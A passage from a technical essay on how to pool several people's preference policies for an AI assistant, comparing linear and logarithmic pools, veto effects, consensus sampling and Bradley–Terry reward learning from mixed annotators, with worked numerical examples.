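The statistician Dennis Lindley objected to the marginalization property because grouping discards information. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, illustrate the point with a man who wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He asks two professors he has never met, and also asks them whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. One says New Jersey with 85% probability and is certain that Nixon is human. The other says New Jersey with 90% probability and is certain that he is not. From the answers about residence alone, equal weights would be reasonable. The full answers suggest ignoring the second professor. A rule with the marginalization property has to use the same weights either way. (Kyburg and Pittarelli concede that people who believe in extraterrestrials might be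 unusually good at keeping track of the celebrities they suspect.)

This version of the objection concerns reliability, so it mostly fails for preferences. Someone's odd taste in wording is no reason to give less weight to their wish for gentleness. Losing information also matters less when the aim is to represent people fairly, which Dietrich contrasts with the aim of gathering everyone's information.

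But grouping can also hide what people want. Both people give gentle critiques a total of 0.32, which looks like perfect agreement, but their full policies show that they would rarely choose the same critique. If they care about the difference, a rule that uses only the totals will overestimate how good the compromise is. Lindley's point then applies to preferences too, and it supports pooling at the level of detail people care about. If they don't care about the difference, the discarded information was irrelevant. We can't tell which is true from the policies alone, but the developer could find out by asking person 1 whether they would mind person 2's wording.

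*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) offers a second reply to the property, credited to Lindley and to Genest and Zidek. A pooled distribution isn't any individual's belief, so it need not behave like one. A pooled policy does govern the behaviour of a single system, but a logarithmic pool can do this without contradiction if the system always uses the same list of actions. Once the developer has fixed that list, the probabilities still add up correctly, and the inconsistency appears only when someone compares the system with one that uses a different list.

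### The conflict with external Bayesianity

The linear pool has the marginalization property, and the logarithmic pool has external Bayesianity, which means that pooling before or after a shared update gives the same result. In *A Conflict Between Two Axioms for Combining Subjective Distributions* (1984), Genest proved that the only pooling rules with both properties always return the same person's distribution.

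The result needs at least three outcomes, since with two the logarithmic pool has both properties. It also requires the rule to work for every combination of distributions and every shared update. Pennock and Wellman also assume unanimity, but Koliander and colleagues show that, for densities, the two properties are enough without it, even if everyone's density is positive everywhere.

The marginalization property requires a linear pool, possibly with a fixed distribution mixed in. A shared update changes the pool's weights if the developer pools first, but not if the developer pools last. If two people have positive weights, the two orders give different results for some policies and updates, as they did when the guideline discouraged blunt critiques. A fixed distribution causes the same problem, because it acts like an extra person's policy that never gets updated. The two orders therefore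 always agree only when one person has all the weight.

Allard, Comunian and Renard (*Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, 2012) find external Bayesianity very compelling, so they would give up the marginalization property when pooling beliefs. A developer pooling policies can keep part of each property. The two-stage rule gives consistent results when we group wordings into meanings. It also gives the same result whether we update before or after pooling, as long as the update treats all paraphrases of a meaning alike, as a guideline against blunt critiques would. The order matters when an update concerns wording, such as a ban on exclamation marks, because the ban changes people's total probabilities for each meaning by different amounts.

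## How far can one person's near-zero probability block an action?

An exact zero from one person removes an action from the logarithmic pool, but a tiny positive probability only makes the action less likely, and enough support from other people can outweigh it. Suppose an assistant orders dinner for ten people with equal weights and has two options, peanut noodles and rice. Nine people give the noodles a probability of 0.9. The tenth person hardly ever wants them:

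| Tenth person's probability for noodles | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Plain product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.997 |
| One in a billion | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| One in a trillion | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.0004 |
| Zero | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

### Exact zeros

Under the logarithmic pool, someone with 1% of the weight can remove an action as completely as someone with 99%, by giving it zero probability. Lee and colleagues call this the veto effect. Statisticians often rule this out by assumption. For example, *Distributed Bayesian Filtering using Logarithmic Opinion Pool for Dynamic Sensor Networks* (2017) requires every sensor's distribution to be positive everywhere.

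A person who gives one action a probability of exactly 1 gives every other action zero. If everyone else gives that action some probability, however small, the logarithmic pool and the plain product always choose it. If two people give probability 1 to different actions, both pools are undefined.

When people pool beliefs, one person's zero can carry valuable information. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, two people start with the same probabilities for two tosses of a coin. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Heads-then-tails is the only sequence that neither has ruled out, so the logarithmic pool correctly gives it a probability of 1, while the linear pool gives it 1/3. The tenth person's zero for noodles, by contrast, is a refusal. It doesn't show that the other nine are mistaken about anything, and the group still has to decide whether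 to respect it.

### Near-zeros

With two actions, it is easiest to work with odds, the probability of noodles divided by the probability of rice, because the normalising constant cancels. Nine people have odds of 9. If the tenth has odds of $\varepsilon$, the pooled odds are

$$\text{logarithmic pool: } 9^{0.9}\,\varepsilon^{0.1},\qquad \text{plain product: } 9^{9}\,\varepsilon.$$

The logarithmic pool's odds are the tenth root of the plain product's, so both pools switch from noodles to rice at the same point, when $\varepsilon$ falls below $1/9^9$, or about one in 387 million. The plain product gives one dish nearly all the probability on either side of that point, while the logarithmic pool's probabilities change gradually.

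In terms of rewards, each of the nine supporters contributes $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, for a total of 19.8. That is enough to outweigh a probability of one in a million, which corresponds to a reward of about −13.8, but not one in a trillion, which corresponds to about −27.6.

The block weakens as the group grows, because with $n$ people the objector's odds enter the logarithmic pool as $\varepsilon^{1/n}$. If one person gives the noodles a probability of one in a million and everyone else gives them 0.9, the pool orders them 0.3% of the time in a group of two, 64% in a group of ten and 88% in a group of a hundred. One person acting alone has to divide their own odds by $2^n$ to halve the pool's odds, which means dividing by 1,024 in a group of ten and by about $10^{30}$ in a group of a hundred. But if the number of objectors grows in proportion to the group, the logarithmic pool doesn't change.

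Under the plain product, each person's objection or support counts in full, whatever the size of the group. Seven people who each give an action odds of 9 to 1 are enough to outweigh one person who gives it a probability of one in a million. The objection has much more effect when the others are indifferent. If the other nine people each gave noodles and rice 0.5, the pooled probability of noodles would be about one in a million under the plain product and 0.20 under the logarithmic pool.

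### The linear pool can't block anything

Under the linear pool, an objector can withhold only their own share of the probability. If one person in ten puts all their probability on an action, the pool gives that action at least a tenth, however strongly the others object.

Suppose nine people are allergic to peanuts and give the noodles a probability of one in a trillion, while the tenth always wants them. The linear pool orders noodles 10% of the time, so it has an 88% chance of ordering them at least once in twenty dinners. If the tenth person gives the noodles 0.999, the logarithmic pool orders them about three times in a hundred billion. But if that person gives them exactly 1, the logarithmic pool orders noodles every time, because the tenth person gives rice a probability of zero and the other nine give noodles a probability slightly above zero. A rule that lets people block actions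 can therefore let one person impose an action on everyone.

### When should one person be able to block an action?

A block is most useful when one person notices a harm that the others miss. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use one to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text. They split the training data in two, so that each protected work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. In their example, each model outputs its own memorised text half the time and otherwise samples from a distribution of ordinary text that both models share. Neither model outputs the other's memorised text, so the geometric mean removes both texts and leaves exactly the shared distribution. The linear pool would output one or the other memorised text half the time.

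Such a block also removes good ideas that come from only one person or model. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir accept this loss in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) because when one model's output stands out, nobody can be sure whether that model is unusually good or malicious.

The tenth diner might have a peanut allergy, might dislike the restaurant's name, or might have a policy that a developer estimated badly. Any of these could produce a probability of one in a million, and in each case the logarithmic pool would order noodles 64% of the time. That is far too often if the diner has an allergy and arguably too rarely if the objection is a whim. The pool's sensitivity to extreme probabilities also rewards people who exaggerate their objections.

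A rule would handle the allergy more safely than a near-zero probability in one person's policy. The developer can ban the noodles outright, but someone then has to decide which objections deserve a ban, since ten people with unlimited bans could easily rule out everything on the menu.

### The smallest probabilities are the least reliable

Unless software has discarded unlikely tokens, a language model's policy gives them near-zero probabilities and almost never exact zeros. The logarithmic pool depends heavily on exactly how small these probabilities are.

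The size of a near-zero probability is hard to learn from data. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the average of $n$ samples is almost always zero for an event much rarer than $1/n$, so sampling can't distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. In the dinner example, the logarithmic pool would order noodles 42% of the time with $10^{-10}$ and 7% of the time with $10^{-20}$. The linear pool would order them 81% of the time in both cases.

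A developer can read a model's probability for a given reply without sampling, but the number may misrepresent the person. A thousand of someone's choices can't show whether they would choose the noodles once in a million dinners or once in a trillion. Training can also magnify errors. A Gibbs policy divides reward by $\beta$, so if $\beta$ is 0.1, underestimating an action's reward by one point divides its relative probability by about 22,000. After equal-weight logarithmic pooling with nine other people, the error still divides it by about 2.7.

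The errors may also be systematic. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) tested models on artificial languages whose true probabilities were known. The models assigned too little probability to valid sequences, especially rare ones, and too much to malformed sequences. If models of people's wishes err in the same way, the logarithmic pool will lower the probability of some actions that nobody objects to.

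Neyman and Roughgarden give a good reason to take tiny probabilities seriously in forecasts. If one expert gives an outcome 0.1% and another gives it 50%, the logarithmic pool is about 3%, compared with 25% for the linear pool. They argue that 3% is sensible if the experts are calibrated, meaning that outcomes to which they give 0.1% happen 0.1% of the time. Without calibration, an adversary can make one expert give a minuscule probability to what then happens, and no method of learning the weights can guarantee good results. Their method still works if the experts are roughly calibrated, provided that none understates a probability by more than a constant factor. A model that underestimates rare events more severely the rarer they are might not meet even this weaker condition.

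Errors in how widely a policy spreads its probability cause similar problems. *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion* (2014) warns that one expert with a mistaken prediction and too little uncertainty can make the combined prediction wrong. Suppose nine people want replies averaging 200 words, with a standard deviation of 100, and a badly fitted model of a tenth person gives an average of 600 words with a standard deviation of 10. If all these distributions are normal, the average length is 567 words under the logarithmic pool and 240 under the linear pool. The tenth policy gives nearly zero probability to lengths far from 600, so the logarithmic pool gives very little probability to most of the lengths the other nine want.

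### Adding a floor

The simplest remedy is to mix a little of the uniform distribution into everyone's policy before pooling, so that no probability falls below a chosen floor. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) describes a precedent from forecasting. For experts who are usually good but occasionally make wild predictions, Vladimir Vovk's method adds a "safe" expert who always gives every outcome the same probability.

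If each person's policy in the dinner example becomes 99% their own and 1% uniform, the logarithmic pool orders noodles 80% of the time, close to the linear pool's 81%. It does so whether the tenth person originally gave noodles a probability of one in a million, one in a trillion or zero. The mixing protects the group from a badly estimated near-zero, but gives the person with an allergy little protection.

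A uniform floor is also a poor choice for text, because most tokens make no sense at any given point in a sentence. With a 1% floor in every policy, the pool picks an essentially random token at least 1% of the time, so a reply of 100 tokens has at least a 63% chance of containing one. Mixing in the shared reference policy instead would avoid this, since the reference gives nonsense very little probability. Each person's policy would then give a reply at least 1% of its reference probability. With ten people, one person's objection could reduce the reply's unscaled weight to no less than $0.01^{0.1}$, or about 0.63, times what it would be if that person gave the reply its reference probability.

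A floor can also undo a deliberate ban. If the developer removes the noodles from everyone's policy and then adds a uniform floor, the noodles get a positive probability again, so the developer has to apply the ban after the floor.

### Capping enthusiasm

A floor limits how much an objection can count. A developer can instead limit how much approval can count, so that many enthusiastic people can't outweigh one serious objection. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, do this by comparing every reply with a reference reply that is good enough. They replace the reward $r(a)$ with

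$$u(a)=\log\sigma\bigl(r(a)-r_{\text{ref}}\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of the reference reply. In the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(r(a)-r_{\text{ref}})$ is the probability of preferring the reply to the reference. Far above the reference, $u$ levels off just below zero. Far below it, $u$ falls almost one point for each point of reward, so objections keep their full force.

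Wang and colleagues designed the method for combining properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If the judgements of a reply on each property are independent, the sum of its transformed rewards is the log probability that it is good enough on all of them. Suppose one reply beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties, and a second reply beats it 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. The two replies' original rewards have the same sum, but if the starting model makes the replies equally likely, the transformed rewards make the first about 1.8 times as likely as the second.

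In the dinner example, if rice is everyone's reference and the tenth person gives noodles a probability of one in a million, the same transform lowers the probability of noodles from 0.997 to 0.0004 under the plain product and from 0.64 to 0.31 under the logarithmic pool. Those are almost exactly the results that one in a trillion produced without the transform. Each supporter can now at most double the odds of noodles, however much they like them, and the tenth person can make rice the more likely choice by giving noodles a probability as high as 0.0025.

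At similar distances from the starting model, Wang and colleagues got more replies that beat its median on both helpfulness and harmlessness by adding transformed rewards than by using the best weighted sum of the original rewards. The benefit depends on choosing a sensible reference. When training on one property alone, they used a stock refusal as the reference for harmlessness and an estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's replies to each prompt for helpfulness. If a property's reference is low, approval levels off early, so training concentrates on the other properties. With people instead of properties, whoever sets each person's reference would affect how much that person counts.

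Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, go further and amplify low rewards. Their best setting makes reward grow only logarithmically above a threshold and doubles every shortfall below it. They applied this only to the harmlessness reward, not the helpfulness reward. A language model judge preferred the resulting model in 75% of harmlessness comparisons that weren't ties, and in 52% of helpfulness comparisons. Without the doubling, helpfulness dropped sharply because the model often avoided answering.

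Both papers combine a few properties that every reply should have, so a very low score on any one of them matters. If the method combined people's preferences instead, doubling a shortfall on the log scale would turn a probability of one in a million into one in a trillion, even if the original figure was an estimation error. Capping approval also means that a reply one person loves counts for little more than a reply that person finds acceptable.

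### Abstaining when people share too little

The logarithmic pool always rescales to one, so it produces an action even when people's policies barely overlap. Kalai and colleagues' method, consensus sampling, can decline to answer instead. It has two settings, a number $s$ and a maximum number of rounds $R$. In each round, the system does the following:

1. It draws an action from the equal-weight linear pool.
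2. It finds the $s$ lowest probabilities that anyone gives that action.
3. It accepts the action with probability equal to the average of those $s$ numbers divided by the average over everyone.

If the system rejects every draw, it abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of bad outputs, the system's chance of producing one is at most $R$ times the average chance under the $s$ models least likely to do so. The system doesn't need to identify those models or the bad outputs.

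When the pooled probabilities come from people, $s$ is the number of people who must give an action a near-zero probability to block it completely. With $s=10$, the dinner assistant uses the linear pool and never abstains. With $s=1$, one person can block any action. The lowest probability anyone gives is one in a million for noodles and 0.1 for rice, so the assistant almost never orders noodles, but it rejects about 90% of draws and abstains 35% of the time even after ten rounds. Kalai and colleagues note that with $s=1$ a single hostile model can force the system to abstain.

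With $s=9$, the lone objector has little effect, and the assistant orders noodles in 89% of the cases where it answers. If one person insists on a dish that the other nine give almost no probability, the assistant almost never orders it. This setting therefore prevents one person from blocking or imposing an action.

The main drawback is abstention. If $Z$ is the sum, over all actions, of the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give each action, the system abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$ after $R$ rounds. With $Z = 0.01$ and 100 rounds, it abstains 37% of the time, and the bound on the probability of a bad output is 100 times the safest models' average. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the reply. The method is therefore better suited to short, constrained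 answers than to essays.

One test of consensus sampling used three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in ordinary-looking pictures. A linear pool would use that source a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling with $s=2$ never returned one of its images, and abstentions fell from 37% with one round to none with four. However, the other two sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. Policies based on different people's wishes would overlap less, so the system would abstain more often.

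*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that abstains less. When the system has rejected every draw, it flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the rejected candidates. To choose that candidate, it keeps the $s$ that came closest to acceptance, or all of them if there are $s$ or fewer, and picks the one with the most support from its strongest backers. With ten people, $s=9$ and at most nine rounds, this is the candidate with the highest probability from any single person, so the variant can return a rejected dish that only one person strongly favors.

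The system could also ask someone instead of staying silent. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a learner that copies a demonstrator but deliberately underestimates the probability of each action. It uses the leftover probability as its chance of asking the demonstrator what to do. If the dinner assistant gave each dish the lowest probability that anyone gives it, about 0.9 would be left over, so it would consult the group before about nine dinners out of ten. That would be tiresome, but a single question could reveal whether the tenth person has an allergy, which the assistant can't tell from the policies.

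## What happens when the pooled models describe choices between options?

Because a preference model covers every menu a person might face, we have to pool people's probabilities separately on each menu, and the results for different menus may not be consistent with each other. Logarithmic pooling of Luce models always gives another Luce model, but linear pooling usually doesn't. Random utility models are a much broader family, and pooling them linearly always gives another random utility model, while pooling them logarithmically sometimes doesn't. This matters in practice because developers usually train reward models on many people's comparisons mixed together, which amounts to pooling linearly and then fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the result.

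### Taking praise off the menu

The Luce model rests on independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the odds between two options don't depend on the rest of the menu. If $p(a,M)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ from menu $M$, we can write the property in terms of odds, as *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) does:

$$\frac{p(a,M)}{p(b,M)}=\frac{p(a,\{a,b\})}{p(b,\{a,b\})}.$$

Luce proved that, when all the probabilities are positive, only Luce models have this property.

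On any one menu, a Luce model is a Boltzmann policy whose rewards are the logs of the options' strengths, so logarithmic pooling again averages people's rewards. If $v_i(a)$ is the strength of option $a$ for person $i$, the pooled model is a Luce model with strengths $\prod_i v_i(a)^{w_i}$ on every menu.

To see what the linear pool does, suppose the two people in the writing-assistant example follow Luce models, and the developer removes praise (B) from the menu:

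| | A, with B available | C, with B available | A, without B | C, without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Person 2 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Linear pool | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The linear pool gives the blunt critique slightly more probability than the gentle one when praise is available and much less when it isn't, even though neither person's odds between the two critiques change. The logarithmic pool keeps their ratio at 1 to 2 in both cases. Removing an option from a Luce model is the same calculation as banning it, so the linear pool's reversal is another example of its failure to commute with a shared update.

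The linear pool correctly describes a population. If half of all users resemble person 1 and half resemble person 2, removing praise would send most of the second group to the gentle critique. A single Luce model fitted to the population's choices from the full menu would instead predict that the two critiques split praise's share almost evenly, giving A 0.52 and C 0.48. The shift toward the gentle critique is more of a problem if the pool is used to rank replies, because whoever draws up the menu can then change the order of two replies by adding or removing a third.

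Psychologists face the same question when they average data across participants in an experiment. *Consistent aggregation of simply scalable families of choice probabilities* characterises when the "average" person still follows a Luce-type model, for stimuli that people judge on two scales, such as a tone's intensity and duration.

### A cycle from three consistent people

With only two options, any probability fits some Bradley–Terry model, so a linear pool of Bradley–Terry models is also a Bradley–Terry model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can fail with three options. Suppose three people with equal weights rank three replies ABC, BCA and CAB, and each person's reward drops by $\ln 9$ from one place to the next. Each person then picks the higher-ranked of two neighbouring replies 90% of the time, and picks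 their first choice over their last with probability 81/82, or 98.8%.

Persons 1 and 3 choose A over B with probability 0.90, and person 2 does so with probability 0.012. The linear pool averages these probabilities, so it prefers A to B with probability 0.60. By symmetry, it also prefers B to C and C to A with probability 0.60. No rewards can produce this cycle. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of the three comparisons are $r(A)-r(B)$, $r(B)-r(C)$ and $r(C)-r(A)$, which sum to zero. Here each is about 0.42. The logarithmic pool averages the rewards instead, and the average is the same for all three options, so it gives 0.5 for every pair.

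If the three people always followed their rankings, each link would rise to 2/3. This is the Condorcet paradox. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show that a Bradley–Terry model can't represent every group's preferences. Both pools describe the three people accurately. The linear pool gives the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer one reply to another, and the logarithmic pool reflects the fact that the three replies have the same average reward.

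### Random utility models

In a random utility model, a person draws a ranking from a probability distribution and picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. Luce models are a special case, because the person can build the ranking by choosing a first option with probability proportional to its strength, then a second from those that remain, and so on. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) describes this link between repeated choices and rankings.

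A linear pool of random utility models is also a random utility model. If person $i$ draws rankings from the distribution $\nu_i$, then picking a person with probability $w_i$ and using their ranking is the same as drawing a ranking from $\sum_i w_i\nu_i$. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) describes the possible random utility models as a polytope whose corners come from people who always follow one ranking, and a weighted average of points in a polytope stays inside it. For choices between pairs, *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits the equivalence between random utility models and mixtures of rankings to Block and Marschak in 1960.

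The cycle above is therefore compatible with random utility. No ranking puts A above B, B above C and C above A all at once, so the three probabilities can sum to at most 2. In the example they sum to 1.81.

Economists use linear pools of Luce models under the name "mixed logit". *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2022) defines mixed logit as an average of logit models, the economists' term for Luce models, over a probability distribution. Mixed logit can approximate any random utility model, a result that *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) attributes to McFadden and Train, so a linear pool of enough Luce models can too. It can approximate fewer of them if every person's reward has to be a linear function of a few measured features.

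Logarithmic pooling of models from the family can produce a model outside it. Suppose an assistant orders one lunch for two people, who each want salad half the time and soup half the time. The menu has salad and lentil soup, and then the restaurant adds tomato soup. Person 1 much prefers tomato to lentil, and person 2 much prefers lentil to tomato.

| | Salad, before | Lentil, before | Salad, after | Lentil, after | Tomato, after |
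|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Person 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Adding tomato soup raises the logarithmic pool's probability of salad from 0.50 to 0.78. No random utility model allows this, because a ranking that puts salad first on the longer menu also puts it first on the shorter one. The rule that an option's probability can't rise when the menu grows is called regularity, and both people's choice probabilities satisfy it. According to *A Nonparametric Approach with Marginals for Modeling Consumer Choice* (2022), regularity is also enough for a random utility model to fit the probabilities when the menus are nested, as these two are.

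The cause is the same as when people divided the gentle critique differently between two wordings. But here, Person 1 stopped choosing lentil only because a better option was added, and may be as content with lentil as before. If so, the extra probability on salad benefits nobody, and pooling in two stages would keep salad at 0.50.

| Models being pooled | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
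| Luce or Bradley–Terry | Usually outside the family | Always in the family, with averaged rewards |
| Random utility | Always in the family | Sometimes outside the family |

### What standard reward learning fits

The comparisons that developers use to train a reward model usually don't record who made each choice. Suppose annotator $i$ follows a Bradley–Terry model with reward $r_i$ and supplies a share $w_i$ of the labels for every pair. With enough data, the fraction of labels that favour $y$ over $y'$ approaches

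$$P(y\succ y')=\sum_i w_i\,\sigma\bigl(r_i(y)-r_i(y')\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry curve that turns reward gaps into probabilities. Mixing anonymous comparisons therefore pools people's choice models linearly. The developer then fits one Bradley–Terry model, with one reward function $r$, to these pooled win probabilities. The fitted reward is generally not the average of people's rewards, because $\sigma$ is curved. Beyond a certain point, a stronger preference hardly changes how often someone picks their favourite.

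The fitted reward does have a simple interpretation. Setting the derivative of the fitting loss with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives, for every reply $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[P(y\succ z)\bigr],$$

where $z$ is a reply drawn from those used for comparison. The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$, its average probability of beating a random rival. The left-hand side is an increasing function of $r(y)$, and it is the same function for every reply. So a reply with a higher Borda count always gets a higher reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for reward learning from people who differ, and Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to score each reply independently. Shirali and colleagues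 show that it also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

In the writing-assistant example, the gentle critique has a pooled win probability of 0.61 against each alternative, and the two alternatives tie with each other. A Bradley–Terry model fits all three pairwise probabilities perfectly, with a reward of 0.45 for the gentle critique and zero for the others. Averaging the two people's rewards instead gives a gap of 0.69. The Boltzmann policy for the fitted reward chooses the gentle critique with probability 0.44, which lies between the linear and logarithmic pools of the two people's policies. The model therefore fits the pairwise choices perfectly but mispredicts how often the two people would choose the gentle critique from all three options.

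Here the reply with the highest fitted reward also has the highest average reward, but this isn't always the case. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer reply 2, by half a point, and the other 10% find it offensive and rate it 10.5 points lower than reply 1. Reply 1's average reward is 0.6 points higher, but reply 2 wins 56% of the comparisons and so gets the higher fitted reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because most of its users are too rich to need it.

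Whether this is a defect depends on how far we trust extreme rewards. The curve limits how much any person's strong feelings can count, so someone with 10% of the labels can move a pooled win probability by at most 0.1. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two orderings agree if people's deviations from the average reward are independent across replies and follow the same distribution for each, with mild restrictions on that distribution. Disagreement then behaves like ordinary noise. The condition fails when people agree about most replies but split sharply over a few, as they might with politics or religion.

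### How the choice of comparisons affects the ranking

A Borda count depends on a reply's rivals, so the fitted reward can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives even if every annotator satisfies it. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's reward | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Type B's reward | 3 | 9 | 2 |
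| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |

With only the first two replies, reply 2 wins 50.2% of comparisons. Adding reply 3, which is nobody's favourite, puts reply 1 ahead of reply 2, with a Borda count of 0.62 to 0.55, because reply 1 easily beats reply 3 with both types, while type A usually prefers reply 3 to reply 2. The average rewards of the first two replies don't change.

If reply 3 had a reward of 4 for both types, the developer could cause such a reversal without adding a reply, just by raising reply 3's share of the comparison replies from 2% to 4%. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited comparisons.

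To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for groups of respondents from their answers to 1,519 questions in 19 Pew surveys. Changing how often each answer appears in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top answer for 136. Moving less than 23% of the probability away from an even distribution was enough to change half of the 306 rankings. These figures depend on a Luce-type model for turning answers into rewards, since the surveys didn't ask for pairwise comparisons.

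Near-duplicates change the mix of rivals too, so the number of paraphrases of one answer affects every reply's Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that weights each reply by how much of the space of possible replies it represents. Adding a paraphrase then changes little, but the developer must choose how to measure similarity between replies.

The fitted reward also depends on how the developer records the labels. Xiao and colleagues point out that most datasets have at most one label per pair, so each recorded win rate is 0 or 1. They prove that the fitted reward then ranks a reply first if it beat every other reply in the data. The same holds if several people label each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. The Borda ranking then becomes a Copeland ranking, which orders replies by the number of majority contests they win.

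With one label per pair, though, the "majority" is one person's choice. Suppose we pick one of our two writers at random for each pair of replies and have them label it once. The gentle critique wins each of its comparisons with probability 0.61, so it beats both rivals only 37% of the time. The labels form a cycle 24% of the time, and in the remaining cases the clear winner is a reply with a lower average reward than the gentle critique. Xiao and colleagues' theorem guarantees that training respects the recorded labels, but those labels may represent the population poorly.

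### Can a better reward model fix the fit?

A more capable reward model can't remove a cycle in the pooled win probabilities. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate this problem from the ordinary limits of a model. They assume Bradley–Terry annotators with equal weights and a reward model that first converts each reply into a list of features, called an embedding, and then scores it. The fit's excess loss, compared with knowing every pooled win probability exactly, is the sum of two KL divergences:

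- The embedding loss measures what the model misses because different replies have the same features.
- The agreement cost measures how far the win probabilities, as they appear through those features, are from the ones the reward implies.

If the features distinguish every reply, the embedding loss is zero and the whole excess is agreement cost. In the three-person cycle, the best single reward gives all three replies the same score. The excess is then about 0.022 nats per comparison between different replies, however good the model is.

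Dong and colleagues prove that, as an embedding becomes more detailed, a lower bound on the first term falls while a lower bound on the second rises. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the sum of the two terms was often smallest for an embedding of intermediate size. The bounds alone don't explain that result, because a more detailed embedding can reproduce any reward built on a coarser one. With unlimited data and an unrestricted scoring function, adding detail therefore can't make the best total worse. The increase in the total beyond the intermediate size must come partly from how the models were fitted, such as from limited data or restrictions on the scoring function.

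### What it takes to recover the average reward

No method can reliably recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Suppose that in one population everyone picks reply $y$ over $y'$ 60% of the time. In a second population, two-thirds of people pick $y$ 89.95% of the time, and the rest pick it 0.1% of the time. Both populations give $y$ a pooled win probability of 0.60, but the average reward gap favours $y$ by 0.41 in the first and $y'$ by 0.84 in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this impossibility for people who always choose the option they value more, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous choice model with at least two types of people.

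Choosing the reply with the highest Borda count still limits the worst-case loss. Halpern and colleagues report bounds for rewards between 0 and 1 and Bradley–Terry annotators with inverse temperature $\eta$. In the worst case, the best reply's average reward is at most on the order of $\eta^2$ times the chosen reply's and, when $\eta$ is large, at least about $\eta$ times. Any rule that uses one comparison per annotator can lose a factor of about $\eta/2$. The guarantee is weaker for more consistent annotators, who have a larger $\eta$, because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel.

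Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect disagreement instead of averaging over it. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each reply, and a cautious developer can train on a low percentile of that distribution. They tested this on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful reply for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Scoring replies by a low percentile cut this to 13% and reduced accuracy on helpfulness only from 68% to 66%.

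To model disagreement, this method assumes that the scores of two replies are independent draws, although the same annotator judged both. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without annotator information, no estimator of the usual kind can consistently recover how much reward gaps vary between people.

Linking just two labels from the same person helps. If the developer asks each person about the same pair twice, the labels show how much the win probability varies between people. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct the DPO loss for the curvature of $\sigma$. In the writing-assistant example, their formula changes the gentle critique's lead over the blunt one from 0.45 to 0.71, close to the true average of 0.69. The correction is only approximate, and a lead of 1.94 also satisfies the same equation. Halpern and colleagues report stronger results for models in which rewards are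 linear in known features. In these models, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator can identify the whole distribution of types, and the developer can then optimise any combination of the types' rewards.

If every type of person labels every pair, the developer can recover the average exactly by keeping only the unanimous labels. For $n$ types with reward gaps $\Delta_i=r_i(y)-r_i(y')$,

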